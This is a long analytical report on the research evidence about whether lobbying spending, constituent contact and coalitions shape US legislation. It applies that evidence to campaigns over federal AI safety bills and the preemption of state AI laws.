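### What lobbyists report about their own success

*Buying Policy?* (McKay, 2012) reached much the same conclusion using a different method. McKay used interviews with nearly 800 lobbyists, each of whom discussed up to five proposals, giving her more than 3,000 observations on 77 issues. She measured success in three ways: the lobbyist's own opinion, the average opinion of all the lobbyists who wanted the same result, and whether the proposal became law.

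Neither an organisation's income, nor its number of members, nor the money its political action committee raised predicted success on any of the three. Sending more lobbyists to work on an issue didn't help. Business lobbyists were no more likely to win than lobbyists for public interest groups, although they believed they won more often.

McKay found that lobbyists did better if they had former colleagues in Congress or the White House, had been lobbying for longer, or contacted Congress and federal agencies. They also did better if they worked in several places at once, such as Congress, the agencies and the courts, and richer organisations were more likely to do this. So money can buy some advantages, even though McKay found no direct link between having it and winning.

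### Evidence that money matters

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to find the opposite, that interest groups and affluent citizens have a substantial effect on federal policy while average citizens have almost no independent effect. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and powerful interest groups. Business groups had nearly twice as much effect as mass-membership groups.

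This finding should discourage a campaign that relies on favourable opinion polls. But Gilens and Page measured which groups supported a policy, not how much they spent on it. A group might have influence because of its money, its members, its expertise or the jobs it provides. Their result is good evidence that organised interests have influence, but much weaker evidence that lobbying spending produces it.

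The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. Gilens and Page looked at the most powerful groups, while most of the organisations in the 98-issue study were much smaller. According to the foundation, which campaigned for open government, Washington is so crowded that only about the top 100 organisations can afford the constant presence needed to get results. In 2009, a business had to spend about $4.9 million on lobbying to be in that group. Adjusted for inflation, Meta now spends roughly that much every quarter.

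This is plausible, but the 98-issue study gives some reason to doubt it. Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many allies each side had from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations. The correlation between this count and success was −0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four. If a few giants usually got their way, the sides with giants on them should have won more often. On 17 issues, though, organisations from the list opposed each other, so at least one of them had to lose. The list was also based on a survey of reputations rather than on spending.

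Studies of corporate taxes give the most striking evidence that lobbying pays. In *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons found that companies which spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower tax rates in the next. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 tax break that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. They found that companies that had lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

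A company couldn't expect its next dollar of lobbying to return $220. The researchers chose a tax break that had passed, so their calculation leaves out what companies spent on failed attempts, such as the one to abolish the telephone tax. Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the lower rate too. And Congress might have passed the law even if fewer lobbyists had worked on it.

If lobbying reliably returned 220 times its cost, companies would surely do much more of it. The economist Gordon Tullock wondered why people spend so little money on politics when government decisions are worth so much. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a research review, applies his puzzle to the car industry, which spent only $70 million on lobbying in 2019, when the American market for new vehicles was worth nearly $500 billion.

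Still, the tax studies show why lobbying may make sense for a company even if its money rarely decides the outcome. Suppose a bill would cost a company $1 billion. Lobbying that cuts the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point saves the company $10 million on average, so it is profitable if it costs less than that. A study of 98 issues would almost certainly not detect an effect that small.

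### Why a weak correlation can hide real influence

Lobbying can work even if companies win less often when they spend more, because they may spend more on the fights they are likely to lose. A company might spend $100,000 on a bill that it has a 90 percent chance of defeating, and $5 million on one where its chance would otherwise be 20 percent. If the $5 million raises that chance to 50 percent, the lobbying has worked very well, but the company still wins less often when it spends more. McKay found hints of this pattern. Outside lobbyists, and firms that had been in Washington longer, were less likely to be on the winning side, and she suspects that clients hire them for harder cases.

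An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators a lobbyist contacts. Legislators who are lobbied and those who aren't should then be alike on average, so any later difference between them is probably due to the lobbying. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four such experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer, so legislators seem to have distrusted the lobbyists rather than ignored the information.

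These results are especially valuable because they are the only ones in this section from a randomised test. But three lobbyists are a small sample, and the experiments tested only one thing that lobbyists do. A company's lobbyist may never need to change a legislator's mind, because she can help a friendly legislator write an amendment or persuade a committee chair to deal with another bill first. The results also offer volunteers limited comfort. If legislators don't trust a professional's briefing, they may not trust one from a worried parent, although a constituent can also offer a vote.

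Current law causes a different problem, which Baumgartner explained in his lecture with a very simple model. Suppose that power, plus some luck, completely determines policy:

Policy = power + luck

Then a change in policy must come from a change in power or from luck:

Change in policy = change in power + luck

The balance of power between, for example, hospitals and insurers hardly changes over two or four years, so changes in policy over that time look random. A study of policy changes could therefore find no link with money even if the rich had shaped all the existing law, because they would have won most of what they wanted before the study began.

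The model is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the near-zero correlations prove little about who holds power in Washington. It also fits AI less well than it fits older subjects. Companies haven't had decades to shape frontier AI law, and AI developers' lobbying budgets are growing fast, so their power may be growing too. Spending might predict outcomes on AI better than it did on the 98 issues, but there have been too few AI bills to test this yet.

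### The answer depends on how one measures influence

The answer can depend on how researchers measure influence. For *How Economic Resources, Lobbying Capacity and Group Type Shape Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) asked 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy how much they spent on politics per year, on a seven-step scale from under 5,000 to over 1 million Swiss francs. They measured influence in three ways and got two opposite answers.

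Each organisation rated its own influence from 1 to 6. Those in the top spending category rated themselves about 1.4 points higher than those in the bottom one. The organisations also named others they considered influential, and the bigger spenders got many more mentions.

The last measure compared what each organisation had asked for with what parliament decided, instead of relying on opinions. The researchers could do this because Switzerland asks interested organisations to comment on draft laws and publishes their answers. Across 44 questions in two energy and climate laws, the bigger spenders did slightly worse. Each step up the spending scale went with about 5 percent lower odds of getting the preferred answer.

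The organisations' opinions could be wrong. People may assume that a rich organisation is powerful because they see it often, and McKay's business lobbyists overestimated their own success. Comparing what organisations requested with what they got can also mislead. Oeri and colleagues suggest that rich organisations may have got what they wanted before the government published its first draft. Parliament could then only remove what they had gained, so they would appear to have lost even if they had shaped much of the law.

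The 98-issue study has the same weakness, because its scores also compare what a side wanted with what it got. A side that prevents a worse outcome can have a lot of influence and still score badly. The technology industry didn't stop California from passing SB 53, but the bill lost a requirement for third-party audits before it passed. A coder who asked only whether the industry got what it wanted would record a partial success at best, and might miss how much the companies had gained.

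### Can volunteers take heart from this?

Although lobbying spending is a weak predictor of who wins, an unpaid campaign does not have a roughly even chance against a rich industry.

The same studies found that having more members didn't help either. In the 98-issue study, the correlation between an organisation's membership and its success was slightly negative, and in the 2007 version of the analysis it was −0.09. Baumgartner said in his lecture that the side with more members won half the time. McKay found no effect of membership. Anyone who concludes from the weak correlation for money that money is useless has to conclude the same about large numbers of supporters.

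Membership figures may be a poor measure of volunteer effort because they count everyone who belongs to an organisation, active or not. Most members of a large organisation never contact a legislator, while the sixty or so people at PauseCon met with congressional staff. But if membership figures don't measure what volunteers do, these studies provide no evidence about whether volunteers are effective. Experiments with messages from constituents are a more direct test.

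The citizen groups that did about as well as businesses weren't groups of unpaid volunteers. They spent an average of about $178,000 each on lobbying, which was less than a fifth of what the average company spent but still paid for professionals. A quarter of them hired outside lobbyists. The finding that an organisation with $1 million did no better than one with $178,000 doesn't show how a group with almost no money would do.

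The study includes at least one group that resembles the AI volunteers. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group with no lobbyists, no campaign donations and, by its own account, no paid staff, wanted African countries to be able to use cheap generic AIDS drugs. The drug industry's trade association, one of the richest lobbies in Washington, opposed this. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. ACT UP's side also included many other citizen groups and Clinton himself, so the case shows that unpaid activists can be on a winning side, but not that they could have won alone.

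The 50 percent win rates compare the two sides of the same issue, one of which is usually defending current law, so they don't mean that a poor group has a 50 percent chance of passing a bill. In the statistical model, a side with few resources that wanted change had a 17 percent chance of getting any of it within two years. One reason money failed to predict the winner is that rich campaigns for change usually failed too. Leech and colleagues warn that their results don't mean it is better to be poor than rich in politics.

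Volunteers who oppose preemption have better odds, because they are defending existing state laws. In the model, poorly resourced sides kept current law 76 percent of the time, though that chance is much lower when the president wants the change. For a treaty to halt frontier AI, even 17 percent is probably too high, because that estimate counts partial successes and comes from a sample that includes requests as small as a better payment rule for social workers.

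## Why is the link weak, and on which AI bills does money matter most?

Lobbying money is a poor predictor of who wins, mainly because both sides of a dispute usually have some and because most proposals fail however much anyone spends. Money has more influence over which proposals legislators work on and how they word them. On AI, it therefore probably matters most in drafting a bill that is likely to pass and least in a public vote on whether to override state AI laws.

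### Rich and poor organisations share sides

In the 98-issue study, everyone on a side won or lost together, and the sides usually mixed rich organisations with poor ones. One of the issues was President Clinton's Patients' Bill of Rights, a set of protections for people with health insurance. According to Mahoney and Baumgartner, its opponents reported spending $41 million on lobbying on all subjects in the period, and its supporters reported $20 million. Yet the biggest spender, the American Medical Association, was a supporter, with $9 million, and the Health Benefits Coalition, which spent only $60,000, was an opponent. Whichever side won, there would be rich and poor organisations among both the winners and the losers.

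Baumgartner and colleagues compared each organisation's resources with those of its allies. On 13 measures, such as staff, budget and lobbying spending, the correlations ran from 0.05 to 0.31. At 0.2, an organisation's own resources account for only 4 percent of the variation in its allies' resources. Because rich and poor organisations are often on the same side, a study that compares individual organisations would find a weak link between money and success even if the richer side always won. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation between resources and success was still only 0.08 when the researchers added up each side's resources.

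Organisations form alliances partly because each has something the others lack. The telephone companies that wanted to abolish the old 3 percent tax on phone bills paid for the whole campaign, but they asked consumer groups and Mexican American organisations to sign letters and come to press conferences. One member of the coalition told the researchers that it had to "put a human face on this". The consumer groups had their own reason to join, since the people they represented paid the tax too. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually oppose each other, also worked together to get federal money for AIDS drugs. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500, and Congress increased the funding.

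### Spending by one side provokes the other

People who would lose from a proposal can ignore it while it has no chance of passing. If it gains support, they start lobbying against it, and its supporters then have to spend more to answer them. Heavy spending is therefore often a sign that a proposal is strongly contested.

The 98 issues fit this account fairly well. Where organised interests were active on both sides, the resources for and against change had a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. Opponents of permanent trade relations with China had a valuable ally in the House Democrats' whip organisation, which counts and gathers votes, but supporters had the White House, three former presidents and the Republicans in both chambers, and they won.

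Baumgartner and colleagues also describe Mark Smith's study of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind. The Chamber can take a strong position only when its members agree. They mostly agree on broad questions such as labour law and health costs, but those questions also unite its opponents. Something similar may happen with AI. A plan to override state laws appeals to many of the companies, but it also gives unions, consumer groups and state officials a reason to work together.

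However, someone has to pay for the response. Public First could answer Leading the Future's election spending because Anthropic and other rich donors funded it. If the only people who object to a clause have day jobs and no lawyer, the company that wants it may face no opposition.

### Doing nothing is the usual result

The telephone companies had no organised opponents, but the repeal they wanted still failed twice. The Senate ran out of time for their bill in 2000. Supporters then tried in October to attach the repeal to a Treasury spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons.

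People who want change also tend to disagree about which change to make. On 22 of the 98 issues, they split into sides that worked against one another, while the defenders of current law almost always formed a single side. Supporters of AI safety rules already disagree about whether to seek a halt to frontier AI, a licence for each model or published safety plans.

Most campaigns are also slow. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues lasted at least six years. Farm groups, for instance, asked Congress after Congress to open trade with Cuba and never came close. Even if money doesn't bring victory, it helps by paying people to keep going after a defeat. Volunteers may well stop after their third loss.

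### Old victories can protect the poorer side

Studies of recent changes in the law miss the many victories that the rich won earlier and that are still in force. But poorer groups can benefit from old victories too, as credit unions did. Credit unions are non-profit lenders that serve a defined group, such as the employees of a school district. By 1999 they were merging and opening branches, and they wanted looser rules on whom they could serve, while the banks wanted tighter ones. The American Bankers Association had many lobbyists, a very large political action committee and contacts in every congressional district, but the banks have repeatedly lost this dispute.

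The credit unions already had a tax exemption and their own federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, whose main purpose is to keep them financially sound. They were also popular. One bank lobbyist complained that people associated them with the small-town lender in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. The banks gave up on persuading the public and tried newspaper editorial boards, but the boards weren't interested in taxing "mom and pop" either. The banks did win in court, but those rulings only sent the question back to Congress.

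The credit unions' case is encouraging for anyone facing a richer opponent, but the AI volunteers are in a much weaker position. They don't have customers in every town, and no agency exists to protect what they want. The three frontier AI bills in Congress would create a regulator that might become a lasting ally of the safety side, though the companies would lobby it too.

### How lobbyists help legislators who already agree

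If lobbying seldom changes minds, companies' heavy spending on it needs explaining. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation that also accounts for two older puzzles: lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, and campaign donations seem too small to buy votes. One study that Hall and Deardorff cite estimated that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each, a sum they point out many individuals could afford.

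Hall and Deardorff's answer is that lobbyists mostly work as free staff for legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little time for any of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one. The lobbyist can supply research, a speech, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes for and against. The legislator then does more of what she already wanted to do. They call this help a legislative subsidy.

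They compare two forms of it, and some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 on AI and 80 on everything else. If *a* is the work done on AI and *o* is the work done on other issues, the office's limit is:

a + o = 100

A lobbyist now offers 20 hours of work. If she writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the office can use the time it saves however it likes, so the limit rises to a + o = 120. If the office keeps the same priorities, it puts 24 hours into AI and 96 into other issues, so the lobbyist's cause gains only four hours from her 20.

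She does much better if she adds an hour of her own for every hour that the office spends on AI, for example by working through an amendment with a staffer. Each hour of AI work then costs the office only half an hour, and the limit becomes:

a/2 + o = 100

| Help from the lobbyist | Work done on AI (hours) | Work done on other issues (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| 20 hours the office can use freely | 24 | 96 |
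| 20 hours that match the office's own | 40 | 80 |

The last row assumes the office still spends 20 of its own hours on AI. It might spend more, because it now gets twice as much done in each hour. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching help, since only a legislator can introduce an amendment or ask a colleague for a vote.

Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee chairs and party leaders, who can achieve more with the same help. They will avoid their opponents and seldom bother with the undecided. No legislator has to change her mind, so a study of votes will underestimate what lobbyists achieve. Hall and Deardorff write that "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised", because organisations that can pay for more help get more work done on their issues.

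Their paper presents a theory with predictions but no new data. The theory does fit what other researchers have seen lobbyists do, and it would explain why lobbyists failed to change legislators' positions in Camp and colleagues' experiments.

A group can supply this kind of help without making donations. Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will welcome public interest groups that have good research, even if they have no votes or donations to offer. But the research takes time and expertise. A volunteer's two-page summary might save a legislative assistant an hour, while the bill that Anthropic circulated in October could have saved an office weeks of drafting.

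### What pressure from the public adds

Hall and Deardorff treat grassroots campaigns separately because these campaigns change how much legislators care about an issue rather than how much help they have. In their example, the American Lung Association teaches parents how air pollution harms children with asthma, and the parents contact their legislators. Legislators who already favour clean air work harder on it, and those near the middle may change sides. Firm opponents keep their position but do less, so that voters can't easily blame them.

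Two of these three effects would never appear in a vote. A volunteer who meets a supportive office and leaves thinking that nothing changed could be wrong, because the office may now spend more time on AI.

Volunteers and paid lobbyists can also make each other more useful. If constituents persuade the office in the table to spend 30 of its own hours on AI instead of 20, and a lobbyist matches those hours, the total work on AI rises from 40 hours to 60. Without the lobbyist, it rises only from 20 to 30. A company can benefit in the same way if it finds constituents who agree with it.

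### Winning allies in government

A government ally can do things that no outside group can, such as schedule a hearing or ask a colleague for support as a favour. Mahoney and Baumgartner used the 98 issues to test what predicts how many officials actively work for a side. They found that the side's combined resources made a clear difference, while an individual organisation's lobbying spending, donations and former officials did not.

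| What the side had | Government allies, other things being equal |
|---|---|
| One more point on the index of combined resources (one standard deviation) | 46% more |
| White House support | 77% more |
| Support from Republican leaders in Congress | 85% more |
| Support from Democratic leaders in Congress | 96% more |
| An extra 100 news stories about the issue | 5% fewer |

Mahoney and Baumgartner think officials look for causes that can win because they have little time. A large, well-funded side that already has a few leaders' support looks likely to win. Too much press coverage may put some officials off because it suggests controversy, although the 5 percent effect is small.

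Money could therefore have an indirect influence that the simple correlations miss, if a side's pooled resources attract officials who then help it win. But the data don't show who got involved first, and lobbyists might have joined issues that powerful officials had already taken up. Based on their interviews, Mahoney and Baumgartner believe the lobbyists usually came first.

The last step is also weaker than it sounds. In the 2008 manuscript, the number of committee leaders and senior agency officials on a side had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success. That explains only about 3 percent of the variation, though this is still more than lobbying money could explain.

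The kind of ally also matters. Citizen groups averaged more rank-and-file allies than businesses did (3.2 against 2.4), but businesses had more than twice as many allies in the White House and party leadership (0.74 against 0.33). When volunteers ask their own representatives to cosponsor a bill, most of the allies they gain will be rank-and-file.

### Issues that nobody fights over

Donations can also affect how hard an ally tries. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a legislator who voted his way on a bill but "did not twist arms". The lobbyist guessed that the legislator was hoping for donations from business, especially the high-tech industry. If he was right, the hope of donations reduced the legislator's effort without changing a vote, so the effect would not appear in the voting record.

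Business has its clearest advantage when no one opposes it. Hojnacki and three colleagues, writing for the political science site Good Authority, give the example of CH-47 helicopters for the Army. Companies wanted Congress to pay for the helicopters, nobody objected, and Congress funded them. Citizen groups that wanted changes to criminal justice had no organised opponents either, but officials mostly ignored them. The researchers suggest that some business requests are simply easier to grant.

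The 98 issues offer mixed evidence for the common claim that business does best on obscure, technical questions because voters aren't watching. Several business victories under President George W. Bush, such as the repeal of the estate tax, received more press attention than important victories for citizen groups, such as limits on chlorine byproducts in drinking water and clearer disclosure of mortgage costs. Obscurity by itself doesn't seem to guarantee that business will win. But a technical clause is hard to notice and harder to understand, so it is more likely to go unopposed, and the advantage of business is well documented when it has no opposition.

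Money could also matter before anyone votes, by affecting which interest groups legislators pay attention to. *Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2020) placed more than 2,600 groups and 950 members of Congress on one ideological scale. The groups showed little conservative lean when each counted equally, but they leaned conservative when those that spent more on lobbying and donations counted for more. If legislators pay attention to groups in proportion to their spending, they get a distorted idea of what organised America wants. The study doesn't show that they do, and opinion on AI safety doesn't divide neatly into left and right.

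### Who gains if an AI bill fails?

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Most bills fail, so it is useful to sort them by who benefits if they do.

| Type of measure | What happens if it fails | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| New federal safety rules | No binding federal safety rules | Companies that oppose regulation |
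| Federal preemption with no new safety rules | State AI laws stay in force | Volunteers and states |
| Federal safety rules combined with preemption | State laws stay, but the federal rules don't arrive | Depends on which rules are stronger |
| Repeal or weakening of a state AI law | The state law stays as it is | Volunteers |
| Funding or other help for the industry | The industry gets no extra help | The industry's critics, if any are paying attention |

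Volunteers have the worst odds on new federal rules. In September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Senator Hawley. Senators expected none of the three to advance. According to Saxena, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House and were waiting for floor time, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. A company that dislikes all these bills can wait to spend money until one of them starts to advance.

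But the companies don't always gain from inaction. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A company might prefer a clear law to a government that can take its models offline with little warning. And any company that wants one national rulebook needs Congress to pass a law.

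### Why preemption is easier to stop, but not for good

Current law favors the volunteers on preemption, but they may have to stop repeated attempts to change it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans had revived the idea in November 2025. Supporters of preemption need to succeed only once. If the volunteers' side has an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping three in a row is only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

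The president and federal agencies can also try to override state laws, and a deadlocked Congress doesn't protect against that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a professional privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. These disputes are settled in agencies and courts, where a good lawyer has more influence than a large group of constituents.

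Bills that combine limits on state laws with new safety requirements are harder to judge. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A volunteer who helped stop it would have protected the state laws but also prevented the audits. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

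If Congress passed a three-year freeze and then did nothing more, the states would get their powers back when it ended. The companies would have to ask for an extension, so inaction would favour the volunteers again. A permanent override would give the volunteers no such second chance, so they should care more about stopping it.

### The vote and the wording

Suppose a bill requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. Most of the public argument will be about whether to have audits. But a lobbyist can accept that requirement and ask for three small changes: cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, exempt models a company uses internally, and let each company choose its auditor. Legislators could then vote for AI audits and tell their constituents so, while the law covered few of the systems that worried them.

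Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind only when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Pressure from voters should have the most effect under the same conditions. A vote on preemption could meet all three, and a volunteer can explain the question in one sentence.

None of this applies when a few staffers are rewriting a definition overnight and need a better version by morning. Paid safety groups can help the volunteers' side at this stage by keeping lawyers on hand, as companies do, but the volunteers themselves play little part.

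Companies have no reason to pay lawyers to improve the wording of a bill that will die in committee. If volunteers make a safety bill more popular, and so more likely to pass, they should therefore expect the industry to spend more on influencing its details, as happened with California's SB 53, which means their success could make money matter more.

### Whose victory is it?

Volunteers are much stronger with allies. Unions bring members and election money, parents' groups can reach conservatives as well as liberals, and state officials have a direct interest in defending their own laws. Paid safety lobbyists can read a draft overnight and tell the volunteers which office to call.

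In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a joint letter to Senate leaders that shows how broad the coalition for AI safety rules can be. ARI (2026) lists Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the signatories. They asked for binding safety standards, independent audits and the right of states to go further than Congress, but not for a halt to frontier AI. The volunteers therefore have far more allies when they defend state laws than when they ask for a treaty.

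Allies don't guarantee success. In the 98-issue study, business won nine of its eleven disputes with organised labour, a worse result for labour than citizen groups' coalitions achieved. Even when a side wins, it's hard to tell how much each ally contributed. Suppose paid groups, unions and state officials had a 60 percent chance of stopping a preemption bill without volunteers, and the volunteers raised it to 65 percent. The volunteers would deserve credit for five percentage points, which is a good return on a small expense. But if the bill failed, they could truthfully say that they had campaigned against it and that it had failed, and many people would credit them with the whole victory.

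The safety side's own money complicates this further. If Anthropic or a foundation paid for the lobbyists who did most of the lobbying, then one rich donor mainly offset another. The volunteers offset the industry's money only to the extent that they achieved something their allies' money couldn't have bought.

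## What does a constituent have that a hired lobbyist lacks?

A constituent can vote for or against the legislator she visits, and a hired lobbyist usually can't. People who encourage volunteers to lobby often give other reasons to think that constituents are more persuasive. Their case has four premises:

- Constituents can vote, so a legislator who ignores them may lose support.
- They show the legislator what people in the district care about.
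- They have no financial stake in the bill, so they are easier to believe.
- An unpaid trip costs time and money, so it shows that the visitor feels strongly.

There is some good evidence that contact from constituents can change legislators' votes on little-known state bills. There is much less evidence that it works because constituents have nothing to gain personally or have made a sacrifice, and few voters seem ready to choose a candidate based on AI safety.

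### What congressional staff report

Campaigners like to quote surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that helps congressional offices run better. In late 2010 it asked 260 staffers what would influence an undecided legislator. According to its *Survey Finds Internet Increased Accountability in Congress*, 46 percent said in-person visits from constituents would have "a lot" of influence, and only 8 percent said the same of a visit from a lobbyist. In a later training presentation for people lobbying with the conservation charity WWF, the figures were 54 and 7 percent.

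The difference is much smaller when answers of "some" influence are included. The figures below are from the Foundation's 2015 survey of about 190 staffers, reported in Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017).

| Type of contact | Staffers who expected "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| In-person visits from constituents | 94% |
| Contact from someone who represents constituents | 94% |
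| Individually written emails | 92% |
| Phone calls | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 83% |
| Form emails | 56% |

Staffers rated a lobbyist's visit about as highly as phone calls. But they rated people who represent constituents just as highly as the constituents themselves, so a paid professional who speaks for a local employer or association may share much of a constituent's advantage.

Staffers may overstate their regard for constituents, because few people who work for an elected official would tell a researcher that voters' visits make no difference. Of those surveyed in 2004, 99 percent said such visits would have at least some influence. Lobbyists sometimes say that offices listen more to them than to constituents, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, since clients pay them for their influence.

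Some professionals take constituents seriously. Dan Danner, who ran the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, named the growth of grassroots advocacy as one of the biggest changes in lobbying during his time in Washington. In the WWF training material, a Republican senator says he has for years told paid lobbyists to get his constituents to write to him.

The surveys have other limits. They ask only about undecided legislators, and Fitch and colleagues accept that many other factors affect the few high-profile decisions that could lose a politician an election. The researchers also left campaign donations off the list, partly because most policy staff don't work on campaigns. That is a fair reason, but it means staffers rated a lobbyist's visit but not the donations that might come with it. The report's sponsors were an association of association executives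 and Broadnet, a company that runs telephone town halls. Both benefit if people believe contacting Congress works, though this doesn't make the answers false.

### Do calls and emails change votes?

An experiment can test what legislators do instead of what their staff say. In 2011, a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The political communication researcher Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole built an experiment into the campaign, which Bergan describes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015). They randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls and set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls for each.

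A consulting firm phoned people in those legislators' districts and read them a short description of the bill. If they agreed to support it, the firm put them straight through to their legislator's office. The legislators in the control group got no calls from the campaign. In the final vote, legislators in the groups chosen for calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

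Bergan had found an even larger effect in a New Hampshire experiment he published in 2009. Legislators there received about three emails each on average, which raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. So few emails may have mattered because a member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,500 people and probably doesn't hear from many of them.

Both estimates are very uncertain. Each experiment covered a single bill, and Michigan's legislature has only 148 members. If half of them had been chosen for calls, a difference of 12 points would have been about nine votes, and chance could easily account for several of those. Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects, because only a large difference looks convincing in a small sample.

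The estimate for phone calls in Michigan was smaller than the one for emails in New Hampshire. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints a passage in which Bergan suggests the opposite, that calls may do more than emails, since legislators say they pay more attention to them. Because the bills and legislatures were different, these two experiments don't prove him wrong or settle which method is better.

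Members of Congress also represent far more people than New Hampshire legislators do. A U.S. House member represents about 760,000 people, so the equivalent of three emails in New Hampshire, scaled by population, would be about 650. The calls and emails that PauseAI US counts in its whole history average about nine per member of Congress. A personal meeting may well be worth many emails, but neither experiment tested meetings.

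Bergan warns that anti-bullying was a fairly obscure issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and he expects constituents to have less effect on better-known, more polarised issues. AI gets far more press coverage than school bullying policies did, although the parties' positions on it are still less fixed than on guns or abortion. His results probably apply best to a minor state AI bill and least to a treaty with China.

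### Experiments that compare constituents with lobbyists

Camp and colleagues describe a 2020 field experiment by Yan that compared the two kinds of contact more directly. A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

One of their own experiments involved a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who cared deeply about veterans' issues and wasn't a highly paid professional. He briefed legislators in a southern state face to face on bills to help veterans, such as a tax cut for disabled veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. The legislative staffer in the same experiment raised support by about 4 percentage points.

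The advocate had sincerity, personal experience and good access, but he can't have been a constituent of more than a few of the people he met. His failure and Yan's result both suggest that living in the district matters more than being an amateur. However, he is only one case, and he was explaining policy while the callers in Michigan simply asked for a vote, so the difference may come from what they said rather than where they lived.

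A lobbyist who can't offer a constituent's vote may be able to make up for it with a good personal relationship. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions when they took a staffer out to dinner, but not when they met at the capitol. The estimated effect was 12 percentage points, about the same as for the calls in Michigan.

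### How well do offices know their districts?

Constituents can tell a legislator something useful only if the office doesn't already know it. Offices seem to know surprisingly little about their constituents' opinions. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They asked them to guess what percentage of constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks on gun sales and a higher minimum wage, and compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

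Most of the staffers' guesses were poor. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staffers with long experience in Congress did no better. Staffers also tended to assume that the public agreed with them, so a staffer who is enthusiastic about AI might not realise how worried constituents are.

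Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups, and less on unions and liberal citizen groups, guessed less accurately. So did staffers whose bosses got a larger share of their donations from the industries concerned. Staffers in places with stronger unions guessed more accurately.

These are only correlations, and staffers who already misread their districts might prefer to talk to business groups. The business groups in the survey were also mostly conservative, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem was contact with companies or with conservatives. Therefore, technology lobbyists may not distort staffers' views in the same way.

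The survey also tested whether donors change staffers' minds. Few people would admit this openly, so half the staffers saw a list of four statements and half saw the same list plus a fifth. The fifth said that they had gained a new perspective on a policy after talking to a group that had donated to their boss. Each staffer reported only how many statements were true. The averages were 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45 percent agreed with the fifth statement. But the margin of error is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 percent. A staffer could also have gained a new perspective from a donor without the donation being the reason.

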